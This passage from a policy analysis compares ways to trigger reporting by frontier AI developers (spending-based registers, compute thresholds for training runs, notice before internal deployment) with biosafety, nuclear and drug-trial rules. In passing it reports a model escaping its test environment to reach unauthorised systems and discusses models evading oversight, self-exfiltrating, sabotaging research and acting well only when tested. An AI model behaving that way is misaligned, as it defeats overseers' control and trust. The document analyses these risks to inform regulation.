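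They argue that a law requiring disclosure for each new model has to define "new", even though developers continually retrain, combine and extend their existing models. An entity-based law can avoid this question and can also cover dangers that belong to no single model, such as a badly guarded algorithmic secret, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or two models that are riskier together than apart. They also warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would discourage companies from testing for them, whereas a spending trigger would leave a company's duties the same whatever its tests found.

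Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They acknowledge the objection that a developer could split its spending among several companies, but argue that courts and bank regulators already have tests for common control and that the few frontier firms would find such a split hard to hide.

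They concede that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this objection. Spending is a reasonable proxy for AI danger only while dangerous models are expensive to build. The select agent program does not have this weakness, because a vial of smallpox virus is as dangerous in a small laboratory as in a large one.

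The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, posted on Representative Trahan's website, mixes the two approaches. To count as a "large frontier developer", a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending fall into a "very large" tier and must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

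A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The requirement works as notice rather than a license, because the provision gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a proper statement. The company identifies itself, its offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, including those who held one in the past five years. The company pays a fee and renews the statement every year, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model or the reported facts change. The Under Secretary publishes the list of filers.

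The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. That is about 1 percent of annual spending for a company at the bottom of the large tier and about a tenth of 1 percent for one at the bottom of the very large tier. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which would probably deter a company more.

Under New York's RAISE Act, large frontier developers file a similar disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the RAISE Act among the state laws that the July bill was meant to displace.

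The spending figures addressed a gap in the draft federal bill of June 2026, which covered only developers with at least $50 million in revenue. A lab that raised billions from investors and trained frontier models but sold nothing would have had no obligations under the bill. This was a realistic case, since Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion within a year without a product.

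The July text closes only part of the gap. Its basic tier has no revenue test, so a lab without sales would have to report critical safety incidents and, if it released a model, publish a transparency report. But registration applies only to the large tier, which requires both the revenue and the spending. A lab that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would not have to register. The bill does not define gross revenue, however, and if interest counts, a lab with $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent would earn $120 million over 36 months and pass the revenue test without any customers. A drafter who wants such labs on the register could replace "both" with "either", or drop the revenue test.

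The bill also counts past rather than planned spending, which delays registration. Suppose a new company with a little revenue spends $100 million a month from January. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording it would be covered at once, because it plans to spend $1.2 billion that year. Under the July text it reaches $1 billion at the end of October and then has 90 days to file, so its first statement is due after about thirteen months.

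Two other provisions narrow the register. The bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which on a literal reading leaves out a subsidiary that the company owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, as HHS must review its list of pathogens, but deliberately allows only increases. HHS can add a virus that turns out to be dangerous, but the Under Secretary could not add a $300 million lab that had found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

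### A known germ and an unknown model

The select agent rules rely on what was already known about the listed pathogens. Doctors know from outbreaks what Ebola virus does, and the virus is much the same in every laboratory. HHS can therefore list it before a particular laboratory has any, a laboratory that orders it knows what it will receive, and possession is a fair proxy for danger.

Officials cannot list next year's AI models in this way, because the models do not exist yet and their developers will learn what they can do only by building and testing them. Officials could name a model after they learn of its abilities, which is roughly what Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency do. HHS also lists some pathogens late. It added the SARS virus nine years after the 2003 outbreak, but the delay did limited harm to the register because the virus in the freezers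 was still the same. An AI developer, however, may have replaced a model several times before officials name it.

A legislature can specify in advance which companies must register. An agency with a register knows which companies to watch, who owns them, whom to call at night and where to send an emergency order. A missing disclosure statement is also easier to prove than a transfer, which, as Upton complained in 1999, officials had to catch in progress. Officials can compare the register with chip purchases, fundraising announcements and published research to find companies that should be on it. Companies know whether they spend $1 billion, and few do, so the agency would receive a manageable number of filings.

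The register does not show capability gains. Suppose a company files its statement in January, and in June a new round of training makes its unreleased model far better at breaking into networks. The statement is still accurate because the company's name, owners and contact people have not changed, and the company renews it the next January with the same details. A pathogen laboratory's registration is more informative because it names the agents and the activities, and the laboratory must amend it before either changes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, and a company's statement need not mention any model.

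Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that an entity-based system could require covered developers to disclose more. At regular intervals, a developer might have to report whether it had found major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or running, and which tests it had used to look for them. Between those dates, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability. The requirement to report tests matters most, because a company that avoided finding a dangerous ability by not looking would have to tell the government that it had not looked. As with California's quarterly summaries, a gain between two filings could still go unreported until the second, unless the company judged its next step with the model big enough to report.

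## Reporting before work starts: reactor construction and large training runs

A register shows officials which companies to watch, but not when one of them begins something new. A law can fill that gap by tying the duty to report to the start of a large project. Under nuclear law, an American utility needs permission before it starts to build a reactor, and a government under international safeguards must give notice of a new nuclear plant before the plant operates. The nearest AI counterpart is notice of a training run, which lawmakers have tied to the number of computing operations the run uses.

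### What counts as building a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Section 50.10 of its rules (eCFR, *License required; limited work authorization*, as of July 2026) forbids anyone to begin "construction" of a reactor on the site where it will operate without a construction permit or one of a few equivalents, such as a combined license to build and operate. The Atomic Energy Act does not define "construction", so the NRC's definition determines when a company needs permission.

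That definition includes driving piles, pouring concrete in the excavation, laying foundations, and assembling or testing parts in place, but only when the work is for one of seven kinds of equipment or structure. Most of these keep the reactor safe, secure it, or serve as emergency centers. A builder therefore needs a permit to pour concrete under the reactor building but not under an office block next door.

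Before its work counts as construction, a company may survey and clear the land, dig the hole, put up fences and warehouses, and build roads and transmission lines. It may also order the reactor's parts, because making them anywhere other than their final position does not count as construction either.

A limited work authorization lets an applicant drive piles and lay foundations before it has the full permit. The applicant must file a safety analysis for that part of the plant, an environmental report, and a plan to restore the site, and it must finish the restoration within 18 months if the project ends. The applicant works at its own risk, and the NRC cannot consider the money already spent when it decides on the permit. This last rule addresses a problem with late triggers, because a regulator that first sees a project after the company has spent a billion dollars on it will feel pressure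 to approve it.

TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded, shows how much a developer can do before it has a construction permit. According to Power Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026), the company applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and broke ground on the non-nuclear part that June. It awarded the contract for the reactor vessel in December 2024. NRC (2026) announced on March 4, 2026 that it had authorized the permit, and TerraPower marked the official start of construction on April 23. By then, lawful site work had been going on for 22 months on a project that ENR, a construction trade magazine, puts at about $4 billion.

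TerraPower also needed an exemption from part of the definition. One of the seven categories covers anything whose failure could cause a scram (an emergency reactor shutdown), which included parts of the plant's turbine side. NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Exemption* (2025) explains why the staff let TerraPower start on those parts without a permit. Kemmerer stores heat in molten salt tanks between the reactor and the turbines, so trouble on the turbine side reaches the reactor slowly. The staff agreed that a failure there could still cause a scram, but judged that it would not significantly affect safety. They granted the exemption in under ten weeks. TerraPower classified the equipment itself, and the staff warned that they would refer any wrongly classified work for enforcement.

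### The 2026 proposal to narrow the rule

The current definition of construction dates from 2007. NRC's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted companies to be able to start work unrelated to safety without prior approval. The commission limited the definition to activities with a "reasonable nexus" to radiological safety or national defense.

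In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. The agency's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published on July 1, 2026, would limit "construction" to work on equipment whose safety function could be impaired by how it is built. Work on emergency centers would no longer count, because the operator must prove in an exercise that they work before the reactor runs. As at Kemmerer, applicants would decide for themselves which equipment falls under the definition.

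A second change would go further for repeat designs. If the NRC had already approved a design and authorized a plant of that design to operate, a company could start building most of another one as soon as the agency accepted its application for review. The company would still need permission before building the reactor vessel and the cooling and control systems, but for the rest of the plant the requirement would be close to giving notice.

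In Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh called exemptions "inefficient" and expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal was still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a separate rule on test data as the first major reactor change to become final under the president's order. A smaller amendment, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), changed the hearing requirements from May 15. Section 50.10 now requires a hearing officer's finding on a limited work authorization only if someone contests the authorization.

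### Iran, Fordow and the 180-day rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can send an inspector to a reactor site in Wyoming, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs do not feed weapons programs, depends on governments to tell it that a plant exists. Its standard arrangement from the 1970s required governments to submit design information at least 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material, which left time to install seals and cameras.

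After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and in 1992 the IAEA's governing board decided that governments would have to send preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant or authorized its construction. Iran accepted this rule in February 2003, a few months after an opposition group had revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule, which required design information only 180 days before a plant received nuclear material, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could alter the arrangement alone.

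On September 21, 2009, Iran informed the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, French and British leaders disclosed that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007 and would start it up in 2011. On Iran's reading, the 180-day rule applied, and even if nuclear material had arrived on the first day of 2011, notice would not have been due until early July 2010. That made the letter at least nine months early. The IAEA counted from the 2007 decision, which made the letter about two years late.

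The governing board censured Iran that November, although it was unclear whether Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Earlier that year, the IAEA's legal adviser had told the board, about a different Iranian site, that following the older wording was hard to call a breach of the agreement as such. Either way, notice had failed to serve its purpose. In 2007 other governments could have argued with Iran about a plan, but by the time of the vote the tunnels existed, the plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and the mountain protected it from most bombs.

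The earlier trigger also has a weakness, because outsiders can't observe when a decision is made. Satellite pictures showed work at Fordow before 2007, but Iran said the first tunnels had been for civil defense, so inspectors could date the digging without knowing when Iran had decided to build the plant. A drafter who wants notice at the decision to build should therefore also name a physical event that outsiders can date, such as the first pouring of concrete, and require notice at whichever comes first.

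### Notice of a training run

A rule that requires a report only once an AI model is released resembles the 180-day rule, because the developer reports something that already exists. Several governments have tried to require earlier reports by using a compute threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Like the IAEA's 1992 rule, the second condition can require a report in advance. The Act's recitals explain that developers allocate computing power well in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the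 total before a large pretraining run begins. A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It covered companies that intended to develop such models as well as those already doing so. The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024, which was never finalized, would have required them to report every quarter on any run above 10^26 that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. With a six-month horizon, most runs should be reported before they start, but a lab that decided on May 1 to begin a 29-day run on May 10 would have finished it before its report for that quarter was due in July.

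California's SB 53 uses a 10^26-operation threshold to decide which companies it covers. A company is covered once it starts a run for which it "has used, or intends to use," that much computing, but it need not announce the run. The July text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website also covers companies that have "initiated" training, but it leaves out the words about intention. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a first-time developer could argue that it has not initiated the training of a frontier model until the count passes the threshold.

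| Rule | Line | What the line does | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Requires notice of the model | Two weeks from meeting the line or knowing that the model will |
| Commerce proposal, 2024, never final | 10^26 | Would have required notice of current and planned runs | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Identifies covered developers | From the start of training |
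| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not law | 10^26 | Identifies covered developers | From the start of training, with doubt about a first run |

### How quickly a run reaches the line

Anyone who knows the size of a cluster can work out how long a training run takes to reach a threshold. The time is the threshold, in operations, divided by the cluster's actual speed. That speed is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform in a second, times the share of that rate the run achieves. The share is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from one another and machines fail.

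Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of the Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, at 40 percent use:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it reaches 10^25 in 2.9 days and 10^26 in 28.9 days.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which large labs installed in 2025 and 2026, each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 such operations a second. The same number of these chips at the same rate of use performs 10^20 operations a second, reaching 10^25 in 28 hours and 10^26 in 11.6 days. The last column of the table gives the running total at the end of the two-week clock, assuming the clock starts when the run passes 10^25.

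| Cluster at 40 percent use | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Total when the EU clock ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-class chips | 2.9 days | 28.9 days | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 Blackwell chips | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 6.1 × 10^26 |

Under the assumptions in the table's middle row, a lab could begin a run on June 1, pass the European line on June 2, pass the American line on June 12 and stop that day. If the notice period began when the run passed the European line, notice would be due on June 16, four days after the run ended. Even on the older chips, any run that stopped short of 5.8 × 10^25 operations would be over before the deadline.

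So the EU rule gives advance warning only through its second half, which applies once the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold. If managers approve the June run on April 15, notice is due on April 29, a month before the start. But a lab that wanted to delay could approve 8 × 10^24 operations first and decide on the rest after seeing early results. It would then know very little about whether the model would pass until a day before the crossing. As at Fordow, the main evidence for the date of the decision would come from the party that made it.

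These cases are faster than usual, because labs seldom give a whole cluster to one run, and the largest runs have taken months. But newer hardware and lower-precision arithmetic are shortening the time needed. A Blackwell chip performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit ones, and the laws count both equally, so the 11.6 days could fall to under six. As runs get shorter, a deadline in days that looked strict when legislators chose it can allow a lab to report after the run has finished, even if the law hasn't changed.

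### Why regulators chose compute

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it knows anything about the model's abilities. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), accepts that rules tied to abilities would be more direct, but points out that people often discover an ability only after training or even after release. By then someone may have stolen the weights. Officials can use compute as a substitute before that happens. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold, but it would not work this early because a model in training has no users.

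Compute can also be counted, either with the hardware sum above or from the model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses on a given piece of text) for each token (a fragment of text) processed. If the two totals differ widely, an auditor has reason to ask why.

Large runs are also hard to hide. A cloud company that rents 20,000 H100-class chips to a customer for 60 days can calculate, without seeing the content, that the customer performed at most about 10^26 operations. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers, or send random chips a cryptographic challenge that a busy chip could not answer in time. He estimates that only five to ten firms are involved, each able to make a frontier run only once or twice a year. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three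 companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he uses for comparison has 6 to 59 worldwide. The checks are weaker for labs that own their data centers, because no outside cloud company keeps separate records.

Belfield proposes requirements that would tighten as risks grew. Developers would at first announce planned training runs, later submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on compliance.

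The reactor rule is hard to apply to that last stage because a half-trained model already has some of its abilities, and engineers can copy it and put it to work. A half-built reactor has no fuel in it and harms nobody, and under the traditional two-step process its owner needs a second license to operate it. Approval before a training run would therefore have to cover what happens during the run, before anyone can say much about the model. Notice at the start, with further reports at set points in the count, would require less foresight from officials and seems a better fit.

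### The case against compute

The simplest objection is that a given ability keeps getting cheaper. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen. If C is the amount needed today, then after t months the amount is

C × 2^(−t/8)

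A tenfold fall takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. On that trend, an ability that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need 10^25 by the spring of 2028, too few to trigger any American threshold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning and released it in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests.

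Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a new danger should still appear first in the largest training runs, giving officials time to prepare before smaller labs reproduce the ability a year or two later. This is a good argument if the largest run also produces the most capable model. That link weakened in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was better at most difficult tasks. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, where extra compute was then improving ability more than it did in pretraining.

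The same shift makes reinforcement learning a problem for reporting before work starts, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a 2025 paper on tracking developers by their computing and energy use, was largely about this problem. A lab can improve a model's skill at programming or hacking in many modest steps, none of which looks like the start of a major project. The American definitions count this later training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds the operations in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" to those of the original run. Reinforcement learning now uses enough computing to affect such a total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company said that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Counting it helps identify covered models, but a lab may cross the threshold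 during routine work, with no start date to report.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to cover with a reporting rule based on training operations. The smaller model has its own short training run, and on the natural reading of the American definitions, the larger model's operations don't count toward its total. When one company owns both models, officials will have heard from that company about the larger one. But if a lab distills a rival's model through a paid account, officials get a notice only from the rival, not from the lab that has gained the ability.

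Better tools can extend a model's abilities months after training ends without adding any training operations, so no trigger at the start of work can catch the gain. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede this. They treat the threshold as a first filter that helps officials choose which models to examine, and they rely on evaluations to judge danger.

### Which runs to add together

Even as a first filter, a compute threshold requires a total, and the laws leave doubt about which operations count toward it. Suppose a lab pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations. One team then uses 1.5 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning in programming, and another uses the same amount to improve a separate copy's biology skills. Each model has taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is under the 10^26 threshold, but the lab has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total. If engineers later merge the two models'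 weights, the merged model probably crosses the threshold, although merging takes almost no computing.

A compute threshold can also cover developers who did little of the training themselves. A startup might download an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adjust it over a weekend. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's total includes the original run, so the startup could count as a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, so the total includes some of the compute used for distillation.

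Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and abandoned models rather than the final training runs of released models. If a reporting threshold counted every experiment, it would measure the company rather than a training run, much like the spending test in the registration proposals. But a threshold that excluded all runs that led to no product would miss an abandoned model that staff kept using.

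Belfield acknowledges that the case for compute would weaken if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved sharply, or developers learned to spread a run across distant data centers. The European Commission may raise or lower its threshold in response, but the FRONTIER Act bars lowering thresholds. That bar is odd because the July text also requires officials to take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a threshold.

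A drafter who keeps compute as the trigger can fix some of this by pairing two triggers, as the Fordow case suggests. The developer would give notice when it commits chips to a run that it expects to pass the threshold, or when the cumulative compute for a model and its ancestors reaches a tenth of the threshold, whichever comes first. A run on 100,000 Blackwell chips would reach a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations after 28 hours. If notice were due within a day, officials would learn of the run with more than nine days of training left.

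## Reporting before first use: human trials and internal deployment

When a developer notifies officials at the start of a training run, the model can't yet do anything worth describing. Drug regulators get their first report later in development, when there is more to report. A company may develop a compound and test it in rats for years without telling the FDA, but it must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, before giving the compound to a person. An equivalent AI rule would require a report before a developer starts using a new model internally. By then the lab has a model to test, and release is usually still weeks or months away.

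### The thirty days before a first dose

The IND rule, Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to clinical investigations. A clinical investigation is any experiment that involves giving a drug to at least one person, even in a single dose. An experiment is any use of a drug except a doctor's ordinary use of one already on the market. Because the rule covers testing on people, a company can no longer avoid it by calling the use a test, as thalidomide's maker did. Researchers can study a marketed drug without filing if they meet several conditions, including that their dose, method and choice of patients do not significantly raise the risk.

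The sponsor (whoever takes responsibility for the trial) sends the FDA a general plan, a protocol for each study, details of manufacturing and of any earlier use in people, and a brochure that tells the trial's doctors what researchers know about the drug. It must also send the results of laboratory and animal studies, so it has to look for harm before it reports.

The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the filing unless the agency objects, or earlier if the agency agrees. The FDA can object by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. For a first trial in people, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading brochure, and too little information to assess the risk. The last ground lets the FDA stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. The agency must explain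 the hold in writing within 30 days, and the trial cannot proceed until the agency allows it.

Sponsors often change a trial once it is running. To exceed the protocol's dose in an early trial, a sponsor must first send the change to the FDA and get an ethics committee's approval, but it does not have to wait another 30 days. If a change is needed to remove an immediate danger to volunteers, the sponsor can make it at once and tell the FDA afterwards.

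During a trial, the sponsor has 7 calendar days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, counting from when it first received the information. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, or worrying findings from animals or other trials. Those 15 days start only when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies, so a slow internal review postpones the deadline.

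First dosing works well as a trigger because it happens on a single day that the sponsor chooses, and the drug poses no risk to anyone outside the laboratory until then. The sponsor can therefore count back 30 days from that date. The drug also stays the same, so volunteers in the second week get the compound that the toxicologists gave the animals, made to the same specification.

Even a single trial can give first doses to several people, however. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart. All six had been dosed before the first fell ill, and all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. A British expert group then recommended giving such drugs to one person first and watching for a time. A lab reporting an AI model could likewise state how many staff will get it first and how long it will watch before giving the rest access.

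### What would count as a first dose of a model

Researchers do not agree on what internal deployment is. Earlier work defines it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). They reject this definition because a model would no longer count once customers could also buy it, even if the company's own copy still had access to far more sensitive systems. Their definition instead covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining core infrastructure.

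*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use as a company's use of unreleased models, or of released models with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than the public version. Like the exemption for studies of marketed drugs, this definition spares a developer from reporting ordinary use of a product already on sale.

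Neither definition gives a date. Suppose a lab gives its staff successive saved copies of one model during a spring:

| Date | Copy | What the lab does | Possible "first dose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 40 | Twelve researchers put questions to it in a chat window | First use by staff |
| March 11 | 46 | Sixty engineers connect it to the company's code and approve each change | First access to company systems |
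| March 20 | 52 | Agents built on it run experiments overnight | First unsupervised work |
| April 3 | 61 | It writes the scored tasks on which the lab will train its successor | First use in building the next model |

The four dates span 32 days. A 30-day wait starting on March 2 would end before copy 61 existed, and the filing would describe a weaker model than the one that later wrote the training tasks.

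First use by staff is the earliest of the four triggers and easy to log. But the first user is usually a tester, and the lab may delete the copy within a week. Officials would receive a great many reports about models that were never used for anything important, much as they would if drug developers had to file an IND when a chemist first handled a compound.

A model's first access to company systems is the closest equivalent to the first dose in a human trial. Somebody has to grant the access, computers record when, and the model's mistakes can now damage something real. But access comes in steps. A model may be able to read the code, then propose changes, then make them itself. A reporting rule could use one step as its trigger, such as the power to change company code or start jobs on the company's chips. A trigger based on granted access would still not cover a case like the one in July,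 when a model got out of its test environment and reached systems nobody had given it access to.

Requiring a report when a model first works unsupervised would match what people fear most about agents, but supervision is a matter of degree. Charnock and colleagues would have developers state whether their models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. An engineer who approves 300 changes in an afternoon provides little real supervision. Models also attempt tasks with nobody watching during reinforcement learning, so a literal reading would trigger the report during training.

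Requiring a report when a model helps build its successor would cover the danger that reaches the public through that successor, which release rules miss. Labs record who or what wrote each change to their software, so they can often find the date when a model began this work. But teams share code, and a model that fixes a bug in a common library has helped build the successor in a small way. The requirement also doesn't cover the risk that an employee steals the model or uses it to plan an attack, which exists whatever work the lab has assigned to the model.

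Of the four, access to company systems looks the most practical because it depends on a decision that the lab makes and records. Successive copies could be handled under a rule like the one for changing a trial's protocol. A lab could file once for a model and all its later copies, with limits on the number of users, the systems it can reach and the hours it may run unwatched, and amend the filing before exceeding a limit. Using the dates in the table, a filing that allowed use by 100 engineers who approve each change would cover copy 46 and later copies used the same way, but the overnight experiments of March 20 would need an amendment.

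The comparison with a drug dose is imperfect because a sponsor chooses the dose, but a lab does not choose how capable each new copy will be. It can limit access, but a limit on ability would work only if the lab kept testing the new copies.

### What developers must report about internal use now

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, including, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act also provides for such summaries.

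The California summary is due on a fixed schedule, regardless of when a lab starts using a new model. Suppose a lab reports at the end of each quarter. If it starts using a model on January 2, the state may not learn of it until the end of March, but if it starts on March 30, the state may learn the next day. Across many start dates, the delay would average about a month and a half. Delaney and colleagues also note that the laws give developers great discretion over what a summary contains. A short summary could comply without mentioning that the lab had a new model.

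The public cannot fill the gaps in a thin summary. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which matters more for internal models than for released ones because a worker may be the only person able to contradict the company.

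In the European Union, the Code of Practice defines "use" to include a developer's own use of its model. Developers who sign it must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and must guard against insiders and against a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Their Model Report must describe how they have used the model, including in developing or overseeing other models. That report is due when the model goes on the market, so regulators receive this account after much of the internal use has happened.

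California has the longest experience with such duties, but on a three-month schedule a developer would have sent only about three summaries by early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check their claims. According to the review, the law is a critical first step, but California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will take over AI research completely. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they have given the state any early warning.

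### Proposals for an earlier report

Delaney and colleagues would replace the bare summary with a report on means, motive and opportunity, assessed for both the model and the people who work with it. Means covers whether the model or an employee could cause serious harm and hide it. Motive covers whether either is inclined to do so. Opportunity covers whether access controls and monitoring would leave them a chance. The harms are sabotage of the lab's own research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, and theft of the model's weights.

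A lab could argue that a new model is safe to use because it is too weak at hacking to get past the monitoring software. Delaney and colleagues expect such arguments from lack of means to weaken fastest, since models keep improving. Arguments from lack of opportunity are stronger if the lab regularly tests its controls by attacking them. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, but it is hard to measure because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. They therefore want evidence on means, opportunity and motive, so that one mistaken argument does not invalidate the whole case. The lab has to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems already pose.

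Under the reporting rule, a developer first asks whether the system is riskier than anything it has released, for instance because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behavior harder to rule out. If so, and if the change undermines the developer's previous safety argument, it sends a new report within 14 days. If nothing has triggered a report for three months, the developer files a routine one, which is meant to catch small changes that add up.

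Charnock and colleagues propose a similar schedule for a different reason. They argue that internal systems change so continuously that there is probably no natural moment to report, so developers should report whenever use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They want developers to report new privileged tasks even if the earlier safety argument still holds. In the table's timeline, the lab would have to report when the model began writing training tasks, whether or not the lab thought this added risk.

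They also suggest what to ask. Their full list covers a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for staff, and they pick out four items as valuable and cheap to provide:

- which worrying behaviors the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how far internal models have moved ahead of public ones in important areas
- what safeguards are in place
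- what share of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

The last item is the most useful for judging automated research. If a lab reported 90 percent in January and 30 percent in June, officials would learn something important, even if the lab had judged no single change significant.

Both schedules let a lab report after it has started using a system, so they are notice requirements. The SAFE AI Act would instead make testing a condition of internal deployment. One of its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, said in the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". If lawmakers wrote "wide use" into the trigger, the term would raise the same problem as SB 53's undefined "extensively", since a lab could start with thirty people and add a few each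 day. The sponsors were still inviting comments on the text in November, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

Other groups have asked for earlier reports but have not specified the timing as precisely. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could threaten everyone, criticizes the 2025 bill of that name for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes in a policy blueprint that developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research. Under the proposal, the government could ask a court to halt internal deployment if other safeguards failed. This resembles a clinical hold, except that officials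 would first have to persuade a judge.

### A wait before the model helps to build the next

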